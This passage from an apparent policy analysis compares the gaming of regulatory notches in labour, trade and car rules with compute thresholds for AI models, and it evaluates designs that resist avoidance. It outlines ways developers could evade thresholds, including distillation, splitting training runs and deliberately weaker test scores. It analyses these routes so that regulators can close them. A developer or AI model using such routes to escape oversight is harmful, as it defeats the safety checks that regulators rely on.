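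Firms can also reclassify inputs. Honda claimed overheads as processing costs, and a company facing a cap on capabilities research could log some of it as safety work.

Other firms describe an activity honestly but move it to where the rule doesn't count it. French stations did this by moving programming to different hours of the day. A developer could do it through distillation, which resembles roll-up because part of what went into the product is not counted.

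Enlarging the denominator works only against a rule set as a share. Nobody has documented it under a compute rule, since the US location shares never took effect and the cap on capabilities research is still a proposal.

A firm can also meet the required percentage with low-value content. Indonesia's phone score gives points for an app's logo, and French stations filled part of their quota when few people were listening. A company facing an upper limit instead gives up whatever its customers will miss least. Nvidia did this in 2022 by reducing the speed of the links between chips.

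Finally, a firm can operate outside the rule. Some car importers paid the 2.5% duty and gave up the benefit of qualifying. A Chinese company that rents restricted chips abroad still gets to use them, so this undermines the rule more.

Brazil's oil companies don't fit any of these groups, because they inflated a forecast rather than a measurement. Efficient training doesn't fit either, since developers pursue it whatever the law counts.

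### Evidence that firms cluster at cut-offs

If a notch changes behaviour, there should be more firms than expected just on its favourable side and fewer just on the other. French law has a notch at 50 employees. Firms with 50 or more must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on about 200,000 manufacturers.

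The number of firms normally falls with size in a regular pattern. In France, unusually many firms have just under 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50. From about 59 employees, the distribution has the same slope as before, but at a lower level. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

Garicano and colleagues infer the cost of the rules from this shape. A one-off cost of crossing would produce a bulge and a gap but wouldn't make larger firms smaller. A cost for every worker would make them smaller, and this downward shift appears in the data. They estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. At the cut-off, the jump in cost is only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, so a fairly small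 notch may be enough to produce a visible cluster.

However, employers supply the headcounts in this tax data. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the same measure from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that reported too few workers jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold, in a pattern that honest mistakes wouldn't produce. Firms with 50 workers became more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that each reported 49.

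The false figures also seem to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% as the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed as the real headcount did. The law bases firms' duties on a different, more complicated headcount than the one on the tax form, and errors in the tax form figure carried no penalty. But that figure was often the only one that unions and employees could see.

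Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. Fines were heavy, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Investment per worker, which firms had no reason to misreport, also rose near the threshold. The researchers' cost estimate changed little when they used payroll data, because it depends mainly on the downward shift above 50. Even so, Askenazy and colleagues seem to be right about the spike, since they used the tax form's definition. Their findings also cast doubt on the 3.4% figure, which was calculated on the assumption that firms above the threshold obeyed the rules.

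In Japan, carmakers changed the product itself. Japan's fuel economy target falls in steps as a car gets heavier, so a little extra weight can move it into a class with an easier target. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined all new cars sold from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram groups and estimated how many each group would have contained without the rule.

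Ito and Sallee found more than twice as many cars at each weight cut-off as at nearby weights. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, the clusters moved to the new cut-offs, which is strong evidence that the rule caused them. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers added an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of vehicles under a rule meant to save fuel. They put the cost of this added weight at around $1 billion a year, based on the deaths that heavier cars cause in accidents.

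The target is tied to weight so that makers of heavy cars don't face much higher compliance costs than makers of light ones. AI laws make similar allowances, and each allowance gives companies a second number to adjust. California's heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue, and the EU's limit for modifying a model depends on the original model's compute.

The clusters in Colombian public purchasing are larger still. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) compares the estimated value of each contract with the legal limits for simpler procedures. Excess over the number predicted by the usual pattern accounts for 86% of the contracts within 5% below the small-purchase limit. Below the limit for full tenders, the figure is 63%. An official can adjust an estimate more easily than an engineer can adjust a car, which may help explain why the clusters are so large.

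Clusters don't always appear. *Adults in the room?* (2023) found no visible cluster of small firms just under the revenue limit for an audit exemption. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of Italy, India and Sri Lanka that found little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes, perhaps because of uneven enforcement or errors in the data.

### What a notch predicts for compute thresholds

A compute threshold should mainly tempt developers whose planned training run is slightly above it. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same commercial value to a model, and that the developer has chosen the most profitable amount. If that amount is x times the threshold, cutting the run back to the threshold costs the developer

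loss = planned training cost × (ln x − 1 + 1/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is tiny for a small cut, because the last few operations barely paid for themselves. The table uses the 2024 estimates of $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26.

| Planned run | Loss from cutting it to 10^25 FLOP | Loss from cutting it to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% above the threshold | $0.03 million | $0.3 million |
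| 20% above | $0.13 million | $1.3 million |
| 50% above | $0.8 million | $7.6 million |
| Twice the threshold | $2.7 million | $27 million |

If the legal duties cost $1 million, a developer would gain financially by cutting back any run up to about 58% above the 10^25 threshold, but only up to about 17% above the 10^26 threshold. The same duties would therefore distort more decisions at the lower threshold.

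Leading developers won't be in these ranges for long. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for years, but a developer whose training compute grows 4.4-fold a year goes from 10^26 to 17% above it in less than six weeks. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year. Most of them will probably never plan a run just above the threshold, though a smaller developer with a steady budget is more likely to.

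The incentive to game a threshold also depends on what happens above it. Crossing the EU or state thresholds brings reporting and safety duties, but the developer can still train and sell the model. Some proposed treaties would be much stricter. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that specify numbers, and all four would prohibit training above some level, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them would also require monitoring or a licence from a lower level, either 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. A ban would give every developer that wanted to exceed the limit, by any amount, a reason to move computation outside the count.

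### Invoices and training records

When a brake maker sells to an unrelated carmaker, both companies record the price, and a tax authority can compare the two records. In AI training, the developer's own logs may be the only record of how many tokens the model processed and which runs the engineers discarded. A cloud provider holds some of the evidence if the developer rents chips from it, but not if the developer owns its chips.

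Askenazy and colleagues could detect the false headcounts in France because employers had also filed a second record, payroll data, for a different purpose and under threat of heavy fines. Without the payroll data, the spike at 49 employees would still look like a sign that firms had stopped growing.

Keeping all the records in one company also has an advantage, because an auditor with full access to an AI developer could follow the whole calculation without the chain of suppliers' reports that NAFTA's tracing required.

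### Few developers, few data points

A regulator can examine each AI developer closely while there are only a few. France had one inspector for every hundred or so firms, but a regulator with ten developers to supervise could assign several inspectors to each. The number of developers it must supervise depends on where the threshold is set. David Sacks warned, in a passage reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., that a cut-off of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If he is right, the regulator would lose this advantage.

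Having few models also makes clusters hard to detect. Suppose developers would normally train 30 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About three of them would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. If developers shrank two larger models to fit under the 10^26 threshold, an analyst would see about five, but chance alone would produce five or more about one time in six. The analyst would need to see seven before chance became an unlikely explanation, since it would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time.

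Those odds hold only if the analyst knows every model's exact compute. In an illustration by Garicano and colleagues, random errors of roughly 15% in firm size leave a visible bulge below 50 employees, while errors of roughly 50% make it almost impossible to see. Outside estimates of training compute can easily be off by 30%, and there are a few dozen models instead of 200,000 firms. The lack of a visible cluster below 10^25 or 10^26 is therefore very weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the threshold.

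### Less compute, same capability

A carmaker can raise its content percentage by changing the price of a part without changing the car. Training a model with fewer operations weakens it, as Heim and Koessler point out, but that discourages large cuts much more than small ones. A developer that planned to exceed the threshold by 10% loses very little by stopping just below it. Japanese carmakers made their cars heavier even though weight increases fuel use, presumably because this was cheaper than meeting the stricter target.

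Better algorithms can remove the sacrifice. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Ansari describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

Content rules also become outdated, as NAFTA's list of traced parts did when carmakers adopted new components. But a car with 75% regional content next year will still have three-quarters of its value from the region, while a model trained with 10^26 FLOP next year will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount this year. Counting compute accurately would not fix this, so experience with catching false or generous calculations is only partly useful for training thresholds.

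### Which lessons carry over

The lesson that applies most strongly to compute is that what gets counted can matter as much as the threshold. US Customs and Revenue Canada reached opposite results for the same Honda engines, and the EU and California can reach different compute totals for the same AI model. The evidence on percentage shares also applies directly to any cap on a percentage of a company's chips. Chip limits don't require an analogy, because Nvidia has designed products for China around a published cut-off.

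The lesson from clustering is weaker. The cases in France, Japan and Colombia give good reason to expect some avoidance just below a compute threshold, but it may involve few models and would be hard for outsiders to see. The finding that a stricter content rule can drive firms out of compliance also applies only loosely to compute. Heavier duties above a threshold would give more developers a reason to stay below it, but even fairly heavy duties are a small part of the cost for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

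Some lessons from percentage content rules don't apply to compute thresholds. A computing operation has no price, so two related companies can't change a training total by invoicing each other differently. A developer also can't get under a threshold for a single model by expanding its other business. The 80% peak estimated for North American car parts depends on car tariffs, so it can't be used to decide where to set a compute threshold.

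## Which ways of measuring resist manipulation

Drafters have several ways to make a percentage or compute rule harder to game. Each blocks some workarounds and makes others more attractive, so its value depends on how much the next-best workaround would cost the firm.

### Counting every stage, with one formula

A cumulative count stops a firm from escaping a rule by moving work to a later stage or to a supplier. NAFTA's tracing did this for imported car parts on its list, and it removed the all-or-nothing test that had decided the Honda case. The EU and California already add up several stages of training within one company. Extending the count across companies would close the gap in California's law for models that two unrelated companies train in turn. Developers would then have to publish a running total with each model, much as NAFTA's brake makers reported their imports to carmakers.

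Heim and Koessler object that many downstream developers fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to measure its compute repeatedly. They also note that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and a model's error, describe only pre-training, so a combined total has no tested link to capability. The objection about repeated measurement is weak for the original developer, which logs its own jobs anyway, but much stronger for small firms. A minimum size for counting later work would spare those firms but would also create a new notch.

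A cumulative count also encourages firms to use inputs that it leaves out. NAFTA's list of traced parts went out of date, and the EU's count omits public synthetic data and the training of a parent model. Tracing is therefore evidence that cumulative counting can work across a long supply chain, but only while the list of inputs is complete.

A single mandatory formula stops a firm from choosing whichever calculation gives the best score, as exporters can under some trade agreements. For compute, a regulator could require both of the EU's estimation methods where records allow, and use the higher result. A developer that gets 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP by counting operations and 1.2 × 10^25 from its chip-hours would then be above the EU threshold. This rule would wrongly include a few developers whose chip-hour estimates were too high. A single formula also gives every firm the same target to design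 around. Nvidia did this when the US controls measured processing speed and ignored memory bandwidth.

### A fixed limit beside a percentage

A company can meet a percentage cap on capabilities research by adding compute for other uses. A fixed limit on the research, such as 30 units of compute, would prevent this. The company could still split into two firms with 30 units each, so the regulator would have to count compute across the whole corporate group, as the AI Diffusion Rule did with chips.

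The fixed number has to be updated over time, because 30 units of compute will achieve more as research methods improve. It also constrains a growing company that has no intention of gaming the percentage. The closest tested example is France's two-minute minimum for songs, which applies alongside the 40% radio quota. The minimum makes it less worthwhile to play short excerpts in bulk, but the case for it is based on arithmetic, not on a count of stations before and after.

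### Joining measures with "or" instead of "and"

The 2022 chip rule joined its two limits with "and", which let Nvidia escape it by lowering only the data-transfer rate. The revoked US executive order also used "and" in its limits for computing clusters. According to Ansari, it required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. A cluster with ten times that computing speed would have been exempt if its networking ran at 90 gigabits per second.

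If a rule imposes a burden on anything above either of two limits, getting under just one of them isn't enough to avoid it. The drawback is that the rule covers more harmless cases. Suppose a regulator has two measures, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. A rule covering any model caught by either measure would miss only 4% of dangerous models, but it would wrongly catch almost 10% of harmless ones.

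| How the rule joins the measures | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either measure ("or") | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both measures ("and") | 36% | 0.25% |

It is optimistic to assume that two measures have unrelated errors. Training compute and training cost both fall when a developer trains more efficiently, so a rule covering models that exceed either threshold would catch few extra models. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used.

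In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) applies the idea to hardware and concludes that rules on models should be combined with a requirement to register computing clusters above a threshold for speed, memory or both.

Nvidia's A800 and H800 show how a rule fails when it covers only chips that are over both of its limits. The 2026 chip rule instead requires a chip to be under both of its limits, but it is too new to show that this approach works.

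### Smaller steps and scheduled updates

If duties rise in steps, developers have less reason to stay below each one. In the earlier example, duties costing $1 million made it worthwhile to cut back a training run planned at up to 17% above 10^26 FLOP. Duties costing $250,000 would do so only up to about 9% above, so a step a quarter the size halves the range. Four such steps at different amounts of compute could lead more developers to cut back than one large step would, although each developer would cut less.

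Ito and Sallee found evidence for this worry in Japan's fuel economy rules, where cars clustered at every weight cut-off. A duty that rises continuously with compute avoids the problem. For example, a regulator could require one day of outside auditing per 10^24 FLOP, so that a run of 10^26 FLOP needed 100 days and a run 10% larger needed 110. This works for audits and fees, but not for duties like incident reporting, which a developer either does or doesn't do.

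*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a US law proposed in 2024 with two compute thresholds. Developers of models above the lower threshold would register them and run benchmark tests, while developers of models above the higher one would need an approved safety plan and a permit before training. The permit is by far the bigger burden, so most avoidance would probably happen at the higher threshold. The article also notes that the 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". A lower threshold for a dangerous field makes sense, but "primarily" makes the rule depend on the share of biological data, which a developer could reduce by adding unrelated data.

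Scheduled updates deal with outdated thresholds, which are a different problem from gaming. The difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months would, so the threshold has to fall if it is to keep covering the same capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes raising it so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. The table assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.4-fold a year.

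| Aim of the update | Today | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the same capability | 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Keep pace with the largest runs | 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^27 |

After three years the two thresholds are more than a thousandfold apart. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator might raise the threshold because the models it covers have turned out to pose little risk. Whoever writes an automatic formula would have to predict all this in advance, so a compulsory review date seems safer. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for doing so. One drawback of a known review date is that a developer can rush a training run through before the threshold falls.

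*Frontier AI Auditing* avoids the choice by defining frontier AI as models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition adjusts automatically as the best systems improve. But a developer can't be sure before training whether it will be covered, because that depends on its rivals' results. A company that doesn't want to be covered also has a reason to score badly.

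### Records that someone else keeps

AI regulators mostly have no second record to check developers' figures against, like the payroll data that exposed French employers' false headcounts. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the revoked US order all relied on compute figures from the developers, with no independent technical check.

Chip sellers' records could provide a rough check on the compute a developer reports. Suppose they show that a developer owns 20,000 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 6.8 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reports a single training run of 9 × 10^24 operations for that period, an inspector can ask how the other 87% of that capacity was used. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as serving customers, but would have to provide it.

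Cloud providers know more because their billing records already include chip-hours and chip type, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as usable now. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Each provider sees only its own customers, so a developer could split a project among several, and identity checks help only if providers share what they find. Counters built into the chips would cover more computing use, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

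Auditors can combine these records with a company's own logs, but doing so takes more staff and exposes more confidential information. Better records limit false reporting, but they don't settle what a rule should count, which was the main dispute in the Honda case.

### The EU rule against assembly plants

An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator extend a rule to firms that have stayed outside it by artificial means. The EU has used one for decades to protect its anti-dumping duties, which are extra import duties on goods that a foreign firm sells too cheaply, typically for less than it charges in its home market.

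In the 1980s, some Japanese manufacturers faced these duties on finished goods such as photocopiers and electronic typewriters. Their affiliates assembled similar goods inside the European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's predecessor, from Japanese parts that carried only normal customs duty. Officials called the affiliates' factories "screwdriver" plants.

A 1987 regulation allowed the EEC to charge anti-dumping duty on the assembled goods, but only if the assembler was related to a manufacturer subject to the duty and had started or substantially increased production after the anti-dumping investigation began. The Japanese parts also had to be worth at least 50% more than all the other parts together. On a machine with €100 of parts, that means at least €60 of Japanese parts, hence the 60% test.

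Over the next 16 months, the EEC imposed duties in eight cases and accepted promises from assemblers to limit imported parts in seven, according to the panel report in *EEC* (1990), from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. The news service SUNS (1988) reported that the EEC ended some duties after assemblers promised to use 40% EEC parts. The anti-avoidance rule had become a content rule, but it applied only to companies with ties to the targeted manufacturers, so an unrelated European competitor could use as many Japanese parts as it liked.

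Japan complained, and the GATT panel ruled against the EEC in March 1990. It found that the duty was an internal charge because it fell on goods made inside the EEC, and that it discriminated against imported parts because domestic parts faced no such charge. The EEC relied on an exception for measures needed to secure compliance with a country's laws. The panel decided that this exception covers enforcing legal obligations, but not stopping lawful conduct that defeats a law's purpose. The assemblers had no obligation to pay anti-dumping duty on parts, so the exception did not apply.

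The panel also condemned the promises about parts, but not the provision itself, which allowed the duties without requiring them. The EEC had unsuccessfully asked the panel to reconsider, according to GATT's *EEC Comments on the Panel Report* (1990), but the WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)* lists the report as adopted.

The EU then changed the rule. The present one can extend a duty to imported parts or to goods assembled in a third country, and it no longer requires the assembler to be related to the original manufacturer. Under the 2016 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, an assembly operation counts as circumvention if:

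- it started or grew substantially after the anti-dumping investigation opened, or just before;
- parts from the country subject to the duty make up 60% or more of the value of all parts;
- the value added in assembly is no more than 25% of the manufacturing cost; and
- the operation undermines the duty's effect, and there is evidence of dumping.

Suppose a bicycle contains €100 of parts, €65 of them from the targeted country. If assembly adds €30, the value added is 30 ÷ 130, or 23%, and the duty can apply. If assembly adds €35, the value added is 35 ÷ 135, or 26%, and the bicycle is exempt. The assembler could also avoid the duty by replacing €6 of the targeted country's parts with parts from elsewhere, which would lower that country's share to 59%. The clause therefore creates two new notches. A dispute over €5 of overheads could decide whether the duty applies, just as a dispute over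 overheads could have decided the outcome for a Honda.

The two tests protect some real manufacturers. *Circumvention of Anti-dumping* (Puccio and Erbahar, 2016) describes two cases about weighing scales that the Commission closed because it could prove that one test was met but not the other. In a case about bicycles, two firms bought about 60% of their parts from China but declared only 40% as Chinese. They had no certificates for the remaining parts they bought there, so the Commission counted those as Chinese too. An EU court agreed that the firms had to prove where the parts came from, but ruled that the Commission must also accept proof other than certificates.

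Careful wording can also leave gaps. In March 2026 the EU's General Court annulled a measure that had extended duties on Indonesian steel coils to coils from Türkiye (VBB's *EU General Court Annuls Anti-Circumvention Extension* (2026)). The Turkish operation had rolled steel slabs into sheets and coils (Mondaq). The court held that assembly means combining several parts (Fidal's *Anti-dumping and anti-circumvention*), so processing a single input didn't count as assembly.

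Between 1995 and 2013 the EU opened 79 anti-circumvention investigations. Puccio and Erbahar classify 60 as involving goods sent through a third country and only 12 as involving assembly, perhaps because assembly plants are expensive to set up and hard to detect. When the EU closed one route, goods sometimes moved to another. After it put a duty on Chinese coumarin, a chemical, it extended the duty to imports from India and Thailand in 2004 and from Indonesia and Malaysia in 2006.

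Puccio and Erbahar mainly criticize the Commission for relying heavily on changes in trade patterns. If European buyers switch from a Chinese supplier to a genuine Thai one, the trade figures can look much the same as if Chinese goods were passing through Thailand. A compute regulator would have a similar problem, because a developer that trains more efficiently after a law takes effect looks like one that is avoiding the threshold.

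An anti-avoidance clause for compute would work best where a developer has no plausible commercial reason for what it did. If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and hands it to a sister company for another 5 × 10^25, a regulator could reasonably add the two together. A clause based on motive would rarely catch distillation, since making models cheaper to run is a plausible commercial reason for it. Enforcement would also be slow. An EU investigation can take nine months, and the compute used in the largest training runs roughly triples in that time at recent growth rates.

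### Designating a model below the threshold

The AI Act deals more directly with models whose capabilities exceed what their compute would suggest. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model below that threshold is also covered if tests show that it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

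The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert (EUR-Lex). The criteria for the decision include the model's parameters, training data, compute, and types of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but didn't (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*).

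Designation makes efficient training and distillation much less useful for escaping the rule, because the regulator can examine the finished model. But it gives developers a reason to hide capabilities, either by making the model do worse on tests or by keeping it for internal use, since the Commission can't easily designate a model it has never heard of. Designation also requires expert staff, and it usually comes after training, when there is something to test. If the developer has already published the model's weights, no later decision can recall the copies.

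The closest precedent is Nvidia's H20 chip, which the US government restricted even though it was under the published limits, then began to allow again four months later. The government could act quickly, but its decisions depended on policy as much as on the chip. The AI Act protects better against arbitrary decisions because it lists criteria and lets a provider request a reassessment if it has detailed new reasons (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

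There is little experience to draw on, because the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

### Regulating companies instead of models

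A law could ignore individual training runs and cover any company above a certain revenue or research budget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. Revenue is easy to measure because large companies already have audited accounts and file tax returns.

The best argument for a company-based trigger is that many safety duties concern the company as a whole. Protecting model weights from thieves, reporting incidents and supervising internal research all continue from one model to the next. The trigger also covers what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the thresholds in the EU, the 2023 US order and the UK's emerging code don't address inference, the running of finished models. A large laboratory also can't avoid the law by training more efficiently.

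Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A supermarket chain may earn far more than an AI laboratory, and a new laboratory may have billions of dollars from investors and no sales. Spending on AI research is a better guide, though it brings back the problem of classifying costs. A company could book research as product development, or pay an outside firm to do it. But companies often want to report high research spending to investors, or to tax authorities that give relief for it, so a regulator could detect some under-reporting by comparing those figures with the ones it receives.

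The more serious objection is that small companies may become dangerous. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost about $4.4 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. A spending limit that covers every capable developer today would miss some capable developers by then.

Evidence on gaming is mixed. French employers misreported their size, but small firms did not visibly cluster near a revenue limit for audits. Splitting a company is an obvious way to avoid a company-based law, so the law would have to use the accounts of the whole group. It would also need a way to decide which of a company's models to test.

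California combines the approaches by applying its heaviest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This protects start-ups, but a rich laboratory can escape the duties if its model is efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. Applying the duties to developers that exceed either threshold would cover that laboratory, along with some wealthy companies whose models pose little risk.

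### Three developers under three designs

This example uses three hypothetical developers. A large laboratory has found a very efficient training method. A small firm adapts another company's open model to read insurance claims. A third firm distils a much larger model, which another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory's model and the distilled model have dangerous capabilities. The insurance model adds no dangerous capabilities to the open model, which regulators have tested and consider safe.

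| | Large laboratory | Small firm | Distilling firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 billion | $20 million | $80 million |
| AI research spending | $3 billion | $20 million | $60 million |
| Compute the firm used for training | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Compute for private synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | None | 1 × 10^25 |
| Compute in the model it started from | None | 9 × 10^25 | None |

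The bare FLOP line covers a firm that uses more than 10^26 FLOP for training. The cumulative version also counts compute used for synthetic data and for any training by earlier companies, but, as the EU does, it leaves out compute used to train the larger model in distillation. The cumulative version also includes a power to designate models below the line. The company-based trigger applies to firms with more than $500 million in either revenue or AI research spending.

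| Design | Large laboratory | Small firm | Distilling firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare line at 10^26 | Missed | Correctly left out | Missed |
| Cumulative count and designation | 7 × 10^25: caught only if designated | 1.1 × 10^26: wrongly included | 3.5 × 10^25: caught only if designated |
| Company-based trigger | Caught | Correctly left out | Missed |

The compute threshold alone misses both dangerous models. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover them, but it would also cover the insurance model. If the resulting duties cost $1 million, they would take 5% of the small firm's revenue and 0.02% of the laboratory's.

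Cumulative counting alone covers neither dangerous model, and it covers the small firm because of another company's work. An exemption like the EU's one-third rule would exclude the firm, which added only 22% to the original compute. But the firm would also be exempt if it had used those operations to teach the model dangerous biology. The company-based trigger's $500 million limit would exclude it too, so only designation could cover it.

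The company-based trigger is the only design that catches the laboratory without anyone having to test its model first. Adding designation would still exempt the small firm and would give the regulator a chance of catching the distilling firm, the hardest of the three to find. Counting the larger model's training would bring the distilling firm's total to 3.35 × 10^26 FLOP, but the rule would then also cover every harmless model distilled from the same source.

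The seller of the larger model could help the regulator. If that model has 500 billion active parameters, 10^25 FLOP generates about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, and an order of that size would stand out in the seller's billing records. If sellers had to report such orders, the regulator would know which small firms to examine. But if the larger model's weights are public, the distilling firm can generate the text on its own chips, and no seller is involved who could report it.
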